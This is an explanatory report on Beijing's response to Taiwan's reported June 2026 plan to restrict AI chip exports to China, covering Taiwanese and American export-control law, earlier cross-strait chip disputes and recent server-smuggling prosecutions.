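# Beijing's Reaction to Taiwan's Proposed Ban on AI Chip Exports to China, June 2026

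## Background: Taiwan's chips, the export rules and who speaks for Beijing

On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Taiwan was considering a ban on sales of artificial intelligence (AI) chips to every customer in mainland China. Mainland media attacked the idea the next day, and the Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Beijing's policy towards the island, did so on 17 June. Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Since 2022 American restrictions have limited which of those chips Chinese companies can buy. The dispute was about whether Taiwan would put similar restrictions into its own law and prosecute people who broke them.

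### Why the chips pass through Taiwan

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the B300, which was involved in the smuggling cases of 2026. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures Nvidia's chips. A bare chip is of little use to most customers, so other firms, many of them also Taiwanese, mount several chips in a computer called an AI server. Data centres install thousands of these servers.

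Taiwan makes "the vast majority" of the world's AI chips, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), which gives no percentage. Associated Press' *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026) also reports that most advanced semiconductors are made there. The industry has lifted Taiwan's stock market to the fifth largest in the world, and according to Bloomberg, its leaders have been uneasy about restricting chip exports.

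The difference between chips and servers has some legal importance because the known Taiwanese smuggling cases involved whole servers, which a control on loose chips alone would not have covered.

### The American rules

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce barred American companies from exporting advanced chips, or the machines for making them, to China without a licence. It applied the same restriction to chips that factories in other countries make with American technology. *調查報告*, a March 2025 investigation report by Taiwan's government watchdog, the Control Yuan (監察院), summarises both restrictions and an October 2023 revision that widened the controls and closed some gaps.

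The second part rests on the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR), under which the United States claims authority over products made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's factories depend on American tools, so an Nvidia chip can go from a Taiwanese factory to a Taiwanese server maker to a Chinese buyer without entering the United States and still need an American licence. Whether a chip needs a licence depends largely on whether its processing power exceeds a certain threshold.

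Washington adjusted these rules twice in the first half of 2026, in opposite directions. In January it made licences available for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to the trade site Brandsit's *Taiwan is cracking down on the illegal export of AI servers*. Then on 31 May the Commerce Department issued guidance that meant Chinese companies could no longer safely avoid the rules by buying through subsidiaries outside China. *US Closes Loophole to Block NVIDIA and AMD High-End AI Chips* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA), cites expert estimates that hundreds of thousands of chips may already have reached such subsidiaries. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, describes the guidance more mildly, as a clarification of existing licensing requirements.

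Taiwanese officials told exporters to obey these rules. 曾 (2026), in *台人涉違法銷售輝達晶片伺服器 經部籲業者勿違規*, quotes the island's trade agency warning firms that the American controls also bind non-American companies and that violators could face sanctions from other countries. But Taiwanese prosecutors enforce Taiwanese law, so Taiwan needed its own rule to make an unlicensed sale a crime in its courts.

### Taiwan's permit system and its gap

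Taiwan already had export controls. Article 13 of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) forbids the export of "strategic high-tech" goods without a permit and requires exporters to declare the true use and user. These goods are usually called strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) in English.

A product falls into this category if the ministry has put it on a control list, chiefly the list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An unlisted product also falls into it if something about the sale suggests that the product could help somebody build nuclear, chemical, biological or missile weapons. The ministry's notice, *戰略性高科技貨品種類、特定戰略性高科技貨品種類及輸出管制地區* (2022), gives examples of such signs, including a buyer who will not explain what the product is for or who turns down routine installation and training.

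A buyer's presence on the ministry's entity list is another warning sign. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the list included al-Qaeda, the Taliban, and companies from China, Iran and elsewhere. The Chinese technology company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC have been on it since June 2025.

The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) require an exporter applying for a permit to submit transaction documents and an assurance of end use from the buyer or the buyer's government. If the goods first came to Taiwan from a country that requires approval for re-export, the exporter must also submit that approval. Taiwanese officials can therefore already demand to see an American licence for an imported product on the control list, but they normally receive no application when an unlisted product is sold to an unlisted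 buyer.

AI chips and AI servers seem to have been in that second position in early June 2026. The ministry reviews its lists every year, and the 18 items it proposed to add in November 2025 covered 3D printing, semiconductor equipment and quantum computers, according to the Taipei Times (2025). IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China* reports that the ministry confirmed in June that talks with Washington on export controls for advanced chips were continuing. In October, the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, still described adding AI servers and advanced chips as a plan, according to 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026).

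Part of the reason is that Taiwan models its lists on international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-member body for controlling arms and dual-use goods, though Taiwan belongs to none of them. The Control Yuan complained that these agreements are decades old and hard to amend, and so lag behind the technology. It urged Taiwan to add controls through domestic law, as the Netherlands and Japan had done.

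But adding AI chips to the list would not by itself have made unlicensed sales to China a crime. Under Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act, a person who ships controlled goods without a permit to a "restricted region" faces up to five years in prison. For shipments anywhere else, Article 27-2 provides only administrative penalties: a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million (at most roughly US$100,000), a suspension from trading of up to a year, or the loss of the firm's trading registration. The ministry's notice lists Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria as restricted regions for all controlled goods, but mainland China only for twelve kinds of chipmaking equipment, such as etching and lithography machines. Unlicensed shipments of any other controlled product to China therefore brought only administrative penalties. This limit was still in force in January 2026, when the consultancy EY explained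 it to clients in *安永稅務焦點* (2026).

As a result, a Taiwanese exporter could go to prison for an unlicensed sale of chipmaking machines but not for an unlicensed sale of the most advanced chips.

Shih (2012), in *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list*, reported a government plan to lift criminal liability for most unlicensed exports to China, which then carried up to five years in prison. Local firms had long asked for the change. Chang Chun-fu, then deputy head of the trade bureau, argued that Taiwan did not need to be stricter with its companies than other countries were with theirs, and that the major economies did not treat China like Iran or North Korea. A colleague added that exporters would still need permits, so the controls themselves would not be loosened.

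Chang's comparison was reasonable in 2012 but ceased to be in October 2022, when the United States began to single out China for chip controls much tighter than Taiwan's. By 2025 the Control Yuan was arguing the opposite of Chang's position, that Taiwan should hold exports to China to a stricter standard than exports to other countries because China repeatedly threatens Taiwan with force.

Changing the policy may not require a new law. Article 13 lets the ministry set both the categories of goods and the restricted regions by public notice. This helps the government because its opponents control the legislature.

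### One server under both systems

Suppose a Taiwanese trader sells a server containing B300 chips to a software company in Shanghai. The company is not on any American or Taiwanese blacklist, and nothing about the order suggests weapons work.

Under US rules, the trader needs a licence from Washington because the chips are above the performance threshold, were made with American technology and are going to China. The buyer's clean record does not remove that requirement. Shipping without a licence violates the rules even though both parties are outside the United States.

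The same sale needs no permit under Taiwan's rules, because the server is not on the control list, the buyer is not on the entity list, and there are no warning signs. The trader therefore commits no Taiwanese export offence by going ahead. Bloomberg reported that officials warn would-be sellers that they may be breaking American rules, but that prosecutors can charge them only under other laws.

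In practice the other law is usually the one against forgery. Sellers have a strong reason to lie, because the American rules oblige manufacturers to ask who the customer is. *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰* (何, 2026) describes a case from August 2026, in which Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 74 servers with B300 chips. By the prosecutors' account, 50 of the servers went to China through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and 8 went through Japan and Hong Kong. Nvidia's procedures called for an on-site check of any customer who bought more than eight high-end servers, and the accused allegedly got past such controls with shell companies, fake websites and forged export papers. The false paperwork, meant to evade an American rule, gave Taiwan something to prosecute. Bloomberg noted that forgery can be a harder standard to meet, and relying on it narrows the cases that Taiwan can bring,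 because a seller who told Taiwanese customs the truth would be much harder to charge.

Small changes to the facts considerably change the result under Taiwan's rules but barely affect it under the American ones. The third row below combines the ministry's notice with the penalties in the Act.

| Unlicensed sale from Taiwan to mainland China | US rules | Taiwanese law, early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
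| B300 server, buyer on no list, honest papers | Violation | No export offence |
| B300 server, buyer on no list, false papers | Violation | Possible forgery charge |
| B300 server, buyer on Taiwan's entity list | Violation | Fine, suspension or loss of registration |
| Etching machine on Taiwan's control list | Violation if the machine is advanced enough | Up to five years in prison |

The plan that Bloomberg reported on 9 June was aimed mainly at the first row.

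### Who speaks for Beijing

The People's Republic of China claims Taiwan as its territory, though it has never governed the island, and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan has its own elected government, army and courts. Its president since 2024, Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), rejects Beijing's claim.

News reports often use "Beijing" or "China" for any mainland source that comments on Taiwan, from a cabinet office to a website, but these sources differ a lot in authority. The Taiwan Affairs Office (TAO) is the most direct source on Taiwan policy. It belongs to the State Council, China's cabinet, and is also the Communist Party's office for Taiwan work. Its spokespeople take questions at regular press briefings, and their answers are the government's stated position.

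The Foreign Ministry's statements are just as official, but Beijing considers Taiwan a domestic matter, so the ministry's spokespeople often refer questions about the island to the TAO. They are more willing to answer when a question involves the United States, as questions about chips usually do.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) speaks about Taiwan less often than the TAO, but exporters have more reason to listen when it does. MOFCOM runs the mainland's export-control list, so its announcements can change what a company may legally ship. TAO statements, however harsh, have no such effect. A MOFCOM notice would therefore be much better evidence than an angry TAO briefing that Beijing meant to retaliate through export controls.

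Xinhua is the state news agency. It carries official announcements, and its commentaries generally stay close to the government line but are not government decisions. Global Times is a tabloid under the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. It has a combative style and often goes further than officials do. Guancha is a commercial website with a nationalist readership. It is subject to the same censorship as other mainland media, but no ministry speaks through it.

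Much of what these outlets publish about Taiwan consists of quotations from experts. Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026), for instance, attributes its main criticism of the chip plan to "a Chinese mainland expert". Such an expert cannot commit the government to anything, and officials can later ignore the remark without withdrawing it. A Party-owned paper is unlikely to print a view of Taiwan that the Party finds unacceptable, so the article shows which criticisms are welcome, but it is weak evidence of what the state will do.

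Official and unofficial voices share a vocabulary. "Taiwan region" implies that the island is part of China, and "the mainland" implies that the other side of the strait is the larger part of the same country. "DPP authorities" avoids the word "government", which could imply a state, and ties the policy to one party. A speaker can then attack Lai's administration while claiming to defend the Taiwanese public, as the expert in the Global Times article does when warning that the DPP authorities will harm "the people on the island".

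Taiwan's legal language reflects its unsettled relationship with China. Its export notice lists Iran and North Korea by name but calls China 大陸地區, "the mainland area", rather than "China" or "the People's Republic".

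## June 2025 to spring 2026: earlier disputes over Taiwan's chips

Beijing had been arguing with Taiwan about chips for a year before the Bloomberg report of June 2026, and much of what its spokespeople said that month came from those earlier disputes. The mainland used export controls against Taiwanese organisations once during that year, in July 2025. Mainland media later described this as a response to a Taiwanese chip restriction, but the Ministry of Commerce had explained it differently at the time.

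### Taiwan blacklists Huawei and SMIC

In June 2025 Taiwan's trade administration added 601 names to its entity list, requiring Taiwanese firms to get a permit before shipping high-tech goods to them. Most of the attention went to Huawei, which designs AI chips meant to replace Nvidia's, and SMIC, the mainland chipmaker whose technology Huawei relies on. *Taiwan moves to restrict China tech* (Nusca, 2025) dates the change to 10 June, but the listing became news only over the following weekend, and mainland outlets usually give the date as 15 June. The trade administration said it wanted to combat arms proliferation and address other security concerns. The Singaporean site Mothership (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that Taiwan had never before used the list against major Chinese companies.

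The listing changed fairly little for TSMC. Quartz's *Taiwan joins the U.S. in blacklisting China's Huawei* notes that American rules had already ended most of its direct business with both companies in 2020. In autumn 2024, however, specialists took apart a Huawei AI chip and found TSMC silicon inside, which exposed TSMC to a possible US$1 billion fine. The listing probably mattered more to smaller suppliers of materials, packaging and factory equipment. According to an industry analyst quoted in Global Times' *Mainland slams DPP for 'selling out' Taiwan amid US tariffs*, more than 30 Taiwanese firms had supplied Huawei over the previous few years, in deals worth tens of billions of New Taiwan dollars.

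The first substantial mainland response was a China Daily editorial of 16 June, *DPP's restrictions sellout of island's interests* (2025). China Daily is a state newspaper published in English, mainly for foreign readers. The editorial called Taiwan's security explanation "nonsense" and argued that the DPP was using TSMC's lead in the industry to win favour in Washington. It also cited the loss of about US$440 million at TSMC's first Arizona factory the year before. The factory had no connection with the entity list, but mentioning them together allowed the editorial to present both as sacrifices Taiwan was making to please the United States.

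The next day, a Bloomberg reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the listing and said Taiwan had acted under American pressure. Guo first accused the United States of abusing export controls to suppress China. He then said that the DPP authorities' "kneeling and ingratiating themselves" would only damage Taiwan, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on June 17, 2025*.

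The TAO did not respond until its briefing on 25 June. Its spokeswoman Zhu Fenglian called the listing "despicable" and "disgraceful", as AFP's *China calls Taiwan's tech blacklist 'despicable'* (2025) reported, and accused Taipei of using "sinister and evil tactics" to curry favour with Washington. She added that the DPP wanted American support for Taiwanese independence, a motive the Foreign Ministry had not mentioned. She also said that technological blockades could not halt the mainland's innovation, according to Xinhua's *Mainland denounces DPP for undermining cross-Strait trade ties* (2025).

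Zhu promised measures to protect normal trade across the strait but did not say what they were. AFP translated her description of them as "effective" and Global Times as "forceful".

At the same briefing, Zhu also answered a question about American tariffs. In April the United States had announced a 32 per cent tariff on Taiwanese goods, then cut it to 10 per cent for 90 days while the two sides negotiated, and nearly 70 Taiwanese labour unions were demanding to take part in the talks. Zhu accused the DPP of betraying the island's strongest industries to appease Washington. In June 2025 the TAO's complaint about tariffs was still separate from its complaint about export controls over the Huawei listing, but over the following winter it increasingly treated them as a single issue.

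### The Ministry of Commerce lists eight Taiwanese organisations

On 9 July 2025, two weeks after Zhu's promise, the Ministry of Commerce put eight Taiwanese organisations on its export-control list. Its Announcement No. 35 banned exports of dual-use goods to them and required exporters to stop shipments already under way. Exporters with a special need could apply for an exception. CISTEC (2025), a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, translated the announcement and related official statements in *中国が輸出管理規制ユーザーリストに台湾企業等を掲載*. It notes that all 71 previous entries on the list were American, and that Beijing had suspended the restrictions on 28 of them in May as part of a truce with Washington.

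None of the eight is known for making AI chips. Aerospace Industrial Development Corporation builds military aircraft, and the Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, a government laboratory, develops missiles. Three shipbuilders, CSBC, Jong Shyn and Lungteh, make or repair naval vessels. The other three, GEOSAT, JC Technology and Gong Wei, are mainly drone companies.

The ministry's stated reason matched its choice of targets. Its spokesperson said the eight entities had deliberately cooperated with separatist forces seeking independence through military force. In a statement the same day, also translated by CISTEC, Chen Binhua of the TAO supported the decision. He called the decision a stern warning to those forces and threatened legal punishment for any company or person that helped them. Neither statement mentioned Huawei, SMIC or chips, and neither did Zhang's (2025) report in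 the next day's China Daily, *8 Taiwan entities added to export control list*.

Eleven months later, a mainland article about the proposed AI chip ban made the connection look much closer. Ruan Jiaqi's *向美递投名状！* (2026), which a Chinese-Canadian website carried on 10 June 2026, recalls that Taiwan put certain mainland companies on its control list in June 2025 and that the Ministry of Commerce *suíjí* (随即), "thereupon", listed the eight Taiwanese organisations. The article later gives the official ground, cooperation with separatists, but then says Chen Binhua responded to the July listing by saying that technology blockades cannot stop mainland innovation. Chen's statement of 9 July does not include that argument in CISTEC's translation. Xinhua and Global Times both report Zhu making it on 25 June, about the Huawei listing. Whether by mistake or not, the article attaches a remark about chips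 to an announcement about arms makers, and a reader would naturally conclude that the July listing was a reply to the June one.

The July announcement might have been retaliation for the Huawei listing. Beijing had promised measures and took one within two weeks. Like Taiwan's measure, it named buyers who could no longer freely receive controlled goods. CISTEC mentions the Huawei listing and Zhu's promise alongside the July announcement but does not claim that one caused the other. The choice of defence firms does not rule out retaliation, because the mainland needs Taiwanese chips and Beijing would have had good reason to leave Taiwan's chip companies alone even if it wanted to retaliate.

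Still, the evidence for a connection is mostly timing, and the official statements suggest a different reason. If Beijing had wanted to deter Taiwan from further chip restrictions, the obvious step would have been to name a chip restriction as the reason. Beijing had also used the list against dozens of American companies before Taiwan listed Huawei, so it did not need the Huawei dispute to give it the idea. The Huawei listing may well have affected when the ministry acted, but there is no proof that the ministry was punishing Taiwan for it, and the 2026 article is weak evidence that it was.

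The ban also seems to have had little effect on its targets. Several of them told the South China Morning Post, which CISTEC cites, that their military work did not depend on mainland suppliers. Aerospace Industrial Development expected some effect on its civilian business and was looking for other suppliers. CSBC bought most of its defence equipment from Europe and the United States, and Lungteh said it could easily replace the mainland parts in its civilian projects. CISTEC was more worried about Japanese exporters. It warned that the ban could apply to goods made outside China if they contained Chinese parts or minerals, and advised firms selling such goods to Taiwan to be careful.

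Taiwan called the ban a weaponisation of commerce, TaiwanPlus reported in *MAC Blasts China's Decision To Blacklist Eight Taiwan Entities*. By September, Beijing was accusing Taiwan of much the same thing.

### Two days of chip controls on South Africa

South Africa does not recognise Taiwan as a state, but the two maintain offices that do much of the work of embassies. In October 2024 the South African government began pressing Taiwan to move its office from Pretoria, the administrative capital, to Johannesburg, and in 2025 it renamed the office and lowered its status. Taiwan believed China was behind this.

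On 23 September 2025 Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs responded by announcing that exports of 47 products to South Africa, including integrated circuits and memory, would need prior approval from late November. BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025) describes this as the first time Taiwan had unilaterally imposed chip export controls on a country.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 24 September, accusing Taiwan of "weaponizing chips" to resist the international consensus that there is only one China, and of deliberately destabilising global supply chains. In the same reply, recorded in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 24, 2025*, he said that the controls would have no substantial effect on South African industry. He said the mainland had about 28 per cent of the world's capacity for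 mature chips, the older and simpler kinds, and had sold South Africa three times as many chips as Taiwan in 2024. He added that China was ready to expand its cooperation with South Africa on chips.

These two claims partly conflict, because if the mainland could easily replace Taiwan as South Africa's supplier, the controls hardly threatened global supply chains. But Guo was addressing two audiences. The accusation of weaponising chips was a warning to other governments about relying on Taiwan, while the sales figures were meant to reassure South Africa that it could ignore Taiwan's pressure without serious harm.

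Taiwan dropped the plan the day after Guo spoke. South Africa had agreed to talk, and Taiwan's foreign ministry asked the economics ministry to hold back the notice. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan suspends tech export rules after S. Africa agrees to talk* (2025) reports that the economics ministry had posted the notice only on its own bulletin system and had not yet sent it to the cabinet's gazette, where it had to appear for two months before taking effect. No exporter therefore ever had to comply with the controls, although news reports often say that Taiwan "imposed" them.

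The government did not give up the idea entirely. In November the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said chip controls were among the options the government was assessing for use if other governments harmed Taiwan's interests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025).

The South African episode did not fit easily with Beijing's usual account of Taiwan's chip policy. In June Guo had described the DPP as kneeling to the United States, but in September Taiwan was using its chips in a dispute over its own diplomatic standing, with no visible US involvement. Guo did not mention kneeling this time and accused Taiwan of aggression.

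### TSMC's American factories and the "hollowing out" charge

Talk of submission returned over TSMC's factories in the United States. Under pressure from the Trump administration, TSMC had announced an extra US$100 billion of investment there earlier in 2025. By December, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was reportedly asking Taiwan in tariff talks for over US$300 billion and help in training American chip workers.

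Reporters raised this at the TAO's briefing on 10 December. Chen Binhua said that Lai's administration had "knelt before even negotiating", had voluntarily given up TSMC and was letting the Americans drain the value from Taiwan's best industries. In an earlier answer he had accused Lai of cutting Taiwan off from the mainland economy while ignoring "the hollowing out of Taiwan's key industries by external forces". The quotations are from the English translation by Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University.

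That answer contained most of the later argument. Beijing complained that Taiwan sold too little to the mainland and built too much in America, and Chen traced both to Lai's wish to win foreign support for independence. These are different policies, though, since a new factory in Arizona may eventually take work away from Taiwan, while refusing to sell to Shanghai does not move any factory.

By mid-January 2026 the New York Times had reported that Taiwan and the United States were close to a deal under which TSMC would build at least five more plants in Arizona. At the TAO's briefing on 14 January, a reporter asked Zhu Fenglian about the report and about fears in Taiwan that TSMC would become "U.S. TSMC". Zhu called the agreement economic plunder and said the DPP was offering the island's core technology as a "pledge of allegiance", in Taiwan Security Monitor's translation. The Chinese term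 is probably *toumingzhuang* (投名状), more literally a certificate of loyalty, which also appears in the headline of Ruan's article five months later. In the classical novel *Water Margin*, a man who wants to join a band of outlaws must first kill someone to prove his commitment. Applied to chips, the term implies that Taiwan is doing something shameful to please a new master and will find it hard to go back.

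Within days, the US Department of Commerce announced the deal. Taiwanese chip and technology companies would invest at least US$250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would provide at least US$250 billion in credit guarantees for companies investing there. In return, the United States would cap its tariff on most Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent, down from 20. This investment memorandum preceded the wider Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), signed in February.

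Peng Qing'en gave the TAO's response on 21 January. He said the United States was using tariffs to coerce Taiwan into investing and was "attempting to hollow out Taiwan's advantageous industries", as translated in CGTN's *Mainland says DPP's so-called trade deal with U.S. sells out Taiwan's interests* (2026). CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster, took its text from Xinhua. Peng's slogan was that the "technology island" would become a "hollow island", in Taiwan Security Monitor's translation.

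To support the charge, Peng claimed that Taiwan was pledging US$500 billion, about 80 per cent of its foreign exchange reserves, or NT$680,000 (US$21,500) for every resident (Li, 2026, *Taiwan-US trade deal slammed as 'sellout'*). He reached that total by adding the guarantees to the investments. He called the sum a "political donation" from each resident, which is misleading because a guarantor pays only if a borrower defaults, and companies that build factories own them afterwards.

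Citing unnamed reports, he said that labour at TSMC's American plants cost more than twice as much as in Taiwan, that equipment depreciation was up to four times as high, and that the gross profit margin was an eighth of the Taiwanese one. In Taiwan Security Monitor's translation of that answer, he also called Taiwan a "pawn" and an "ATM" in American eyes.

His best evidence was a figure of 40 per cent, the share of Taiwan's chip supply chain that he said was at risk of moving to the United States. The TAO's figure came from an American official, Lutnick, who had told the American channel CNBC that he wanted to bring 40 per cent over before President Trump's term ended in 2029. Lutnick was stating a goal, however, and Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taiwanese economic research institute, expected less than 15 per cent of TSMC's advanced processes to move by then, according to CNA's *Less than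 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026).

Some people in Taiwan were receptive to the charge, and the agreement still needed approval from a legislature that the government did not control. Li quotes Cheng Li-wun, chair of the Kuomintang, the largest opposition party, as saying that forcing Taiwan's technology, talent and capital overseas amounted to a serious security crisis. Her objection overlapped with Beijing's, which made it easier for the TAO to claim that it was defending the Taiwanese public.

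Local mainland papers soon repeated the charge in cruder terms. On 29 January, 海峡导报 (2026), a newspaper in Xiamen, printed a cartoon whose caption called the investments and supply-chain cooperation a complete "hollowing out of Taiwan" (掏空台湾). It described Lai's conduct as that of a *hanjian*, a traitor to the Chinese people.

On 5 February TSMC announced that its second plant in Kumamoto, Japan, would make very advanced 3-nanometre chips, citing growing demand for AI, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to make advanced 3nm chips in Japan* (2026) reported. Peng had argued that American tariffs were forcing the company abroad, but that does not easily explain a plant in Japan.

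### Recurring phrases and actual penalties

The table shows who made each charge and when. Chen, Zhu and Peng all spoke for the TAO, and Guo for the Foreign Ministry.

| Charge | Huawei listing and tariffs, June 2025 | South Africa, September 2025 | TSMC and the memorandum, December 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | Guo | None | Chen, Zhu, Peng |
| Currying favour with the US | China Daily, Guo, Zhu | None | Chen, Zhu, Peng |
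| Selling out Taiwan | China Daily, Zhu | None | Chen, Zhu, Peng |
| Hollowing out its industries | None | None | Chen, Peng |
| Cutting off trade will fail | Zhu | Guo | Peng |

The image of kneeling is even more common than English readers would notice. In China Daily, Li quotes Peng condemning a "complete capitulation" presented as a "Taiwan model", but Taiwan Security Monitor translates the same remark as a "complete kneel-down". With China Daily's milder wording, readers can't tell that Peng was repeating an image Guo had used seven months earlier.

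Beijing imposed penalties much less often than it issued insults, and harsher insults did not consistently bring more penalties. The TAO used some of its harshest language about the investment memorandum, but it neither announced nor threatened a penalty in its answers on the subject. Guo's criticism over South Africa came with an offer to sell more mainland chips there. Only the Huawei listing was followed by export restrictions on Taiwanese organisations, and the Ministry of Commerce gave a different reason for the restrictions.

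The TAO can impose its own penalties, but these target people and do not involve export licences. On 7 January 2026, a week before Zhu's "pledge of allegiance" remark, it named two Taiwanese politicians as "diehard" supporters of independence. It barred them and their families from the mainland, Hong Kong and Macao, and said businesses connected with them could not make money on the mainland. It also declared a Taiwanese prosecutor an accomplice of the independence movement and promised to hold her legally accountable for life. In Taiwan Security Monitor's translation, the accusations concern separatist speech, textbooks, and the persecution of people who favour ties with the mainland, and none involves chips.

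## 9 June 2026: what Taiwan was reported to be planning

In June 2026, Taiwan was considering a control much wider than the Huawei listing. Hawkins and Wu wrote in *Taiwan mulling curbs on AI chip exports to China*, the first version of the Bloomberg report, that officials might restrict AI chip sales to all customers in China, not only companies on the entity list. Taiwan could then prosecute smuggling AI chips to China as a crime in itself, which it had never been able to do.

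The two reporters relied on people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the subject was sensitive. One of these people said Taiwan would probably restrict chips above a certain level of processing power, as Washington does. The article gave no figure for the threshold.

Such a threshold could resemble the American limits, which are based partly on total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 2,000 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Since January, chips had been eligible for case-by-case American licences for export to China if they were below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Reportedly Mulls Tighter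 AI Chip Export Rules on China Beyond Huawei* (2026), which cited Tom's Hardware for the figures. More powerful chips, such as the B300, remained restricted.

The plan is better described as a ban on unlicensed sales than as a complete ban. If Taiwan copied the American approach, an exporter could still apply to sell an H200 to a Chinese company, and officials might agree. For the most powerful chips, the plan would in practice be close to a complete ban. Global Times called it a ban in its headline the next day, and many later accounts did the same.

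### What Taiwan had not decided

Taiwan had agreed to follow the American approach "directionally", according to the report, but had not fully decided how far to go. Officials also had to finish the details before senior people on both sides could review and approve what Hawkins and Wu called a "potential deal".

The reports did not give the details, but some of the choices Taiwan would face are fairly clear from the American rules. Taiwan would have to decide whether an American licence was enough or whether the exporter needed a separate Taiwanese permit. It could limit the control to buyers in China or, as Washington had just done, extend it to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It would also need a policy for the next time Washington loosened its rules, because a Taiwanese rule with a fixed threshold could then end up stricter than the American one.

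The report was fairly good evidence that officials were working on an export control, but weaker evidence of what the control would contain. The point about processing power came from one anonymous person, who said only that it was likely.

Bloomberg expected the controls, if adopted, to be among the most far-reaching steps Lai's administration had taken to protect Taiwan's technology and security. It also mentioned two earlier cases that had nothing to do with China. In April a Taiwanese court had sentenced an engineer at Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment, to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's data. The previous November prosecutors had searched the homes of a former TSMC executive whom they suspected of passing trade secrets to the American company Intel. These cases weaken the claim that Taiwan protects its chip industry only to please Washington, although the export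 controls did come out of talks with the United States.

### The smuggling case of May 2026

The plan's stated purpose was to stop people from diverting advanced hardware, especially servers with Nvidia chips, to China. Taiwan had made its first known detentions for such diversion a few weeks earlier.

On 20 May prosecutors in the northern port of Keelung sent coast guard investigators to search 12 locations across four cities. The next day a court ordered three men detained. Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* gives their surnames as You, Wang and Chen. Prosecutors said the men had bought dozens of servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) and planned to ship them by sea to Hong Kong. The men allegedly gave customs a false name for the goods and falsely declared that they were going to a country in Northeast Asia.

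Focus Taiwan reported that investigators seized 50 servers, luxury cars and NT$9 million in cash, and that the men had already shipped more than ten other servers to Hong Kong. AFP's *Taiwan probes alleged attempt to smuggle Nvidia chips to China* quotes a prosecutors' spokesman as saying that some of roughly 50 servers had left the island, which would make the total smaller than Focus Taiwan's. Prosecutors were still trying to find out whether the servers that reached Hong Kong had gone on to the mainland.

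The main charge was forgery, although prosecutors said in a statement that the suspects knew about the American restrictions and went ahead for "huge profits" (quoted in Associated Press, *Taiwan prosecutors investigate 3 people over Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, 2026).

Prosecutors valued the servers at about NT$10 million (US$312,500) each, which shows why the plan included criminal penalties. If Taiwan had only added AI servers to its control list, the largest fine for shipping them to mainland China without a permit would have been NT$3 million, less than a third of the price of one server. The authorities could also have revoked the exporter's trading registration, but a smuggler who works through shell companies can replace one fairly easily. Smugglers could treat either penalty as a business expense much more easily than a prison sentence.

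The government was still cautious about publicity. The prosecutors' press release did not name Japan, the alleged transit country, according to Hawkins and Wu. It also left out the authorities' suspicion that at least one batch had already passed through Japan to Hong Kong.

In March, American prosecutors had brought a much larger case involving the same manufacturer, Supermicro. They charged one of its senior vice presidents and two other people with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars to China. The Keelung prosecutors' spokesman told AFP it was too early to know whether the two cases were connected.

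### The trade agreement with Washington

Bloomberg's sources described the chip controls as part of Taiwan's continuing trade talks with the United States. The two sides had already signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) in Washington on 12 February. The Global Taiwan Institute's *What’s In the New US-Taiwan “Agreement on Reciprocal Trade”?* (2026) calls it their most significant trade agreement in decades and says it will remove or reduce up to 99 per cent of tariff barriers.

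The United States and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations, so they made the agreement through the American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy, and TECRO, its Taiwanese counterpart in Washington. The agreement defines the Taiwanese side's territory as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", Taiwan's name in the World Trade Organization.

The ART is mainly about tariffs, investment and purchases, which USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* lists first, but it also includes commitments on export controls. After the signing, Taiwan's legislature still had to approve the agreement before those commitments could take effect. The Global Taiwan Institute expected this to be the hardest step.

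The chip controls could go ahead separately, by ministry notice. The ART seems to have left their details open in February, since officials were negotiating over advanced chips in June. Lai had already pledged in 2025 to address American concerns about export controls, but he did not say what those concerns were.

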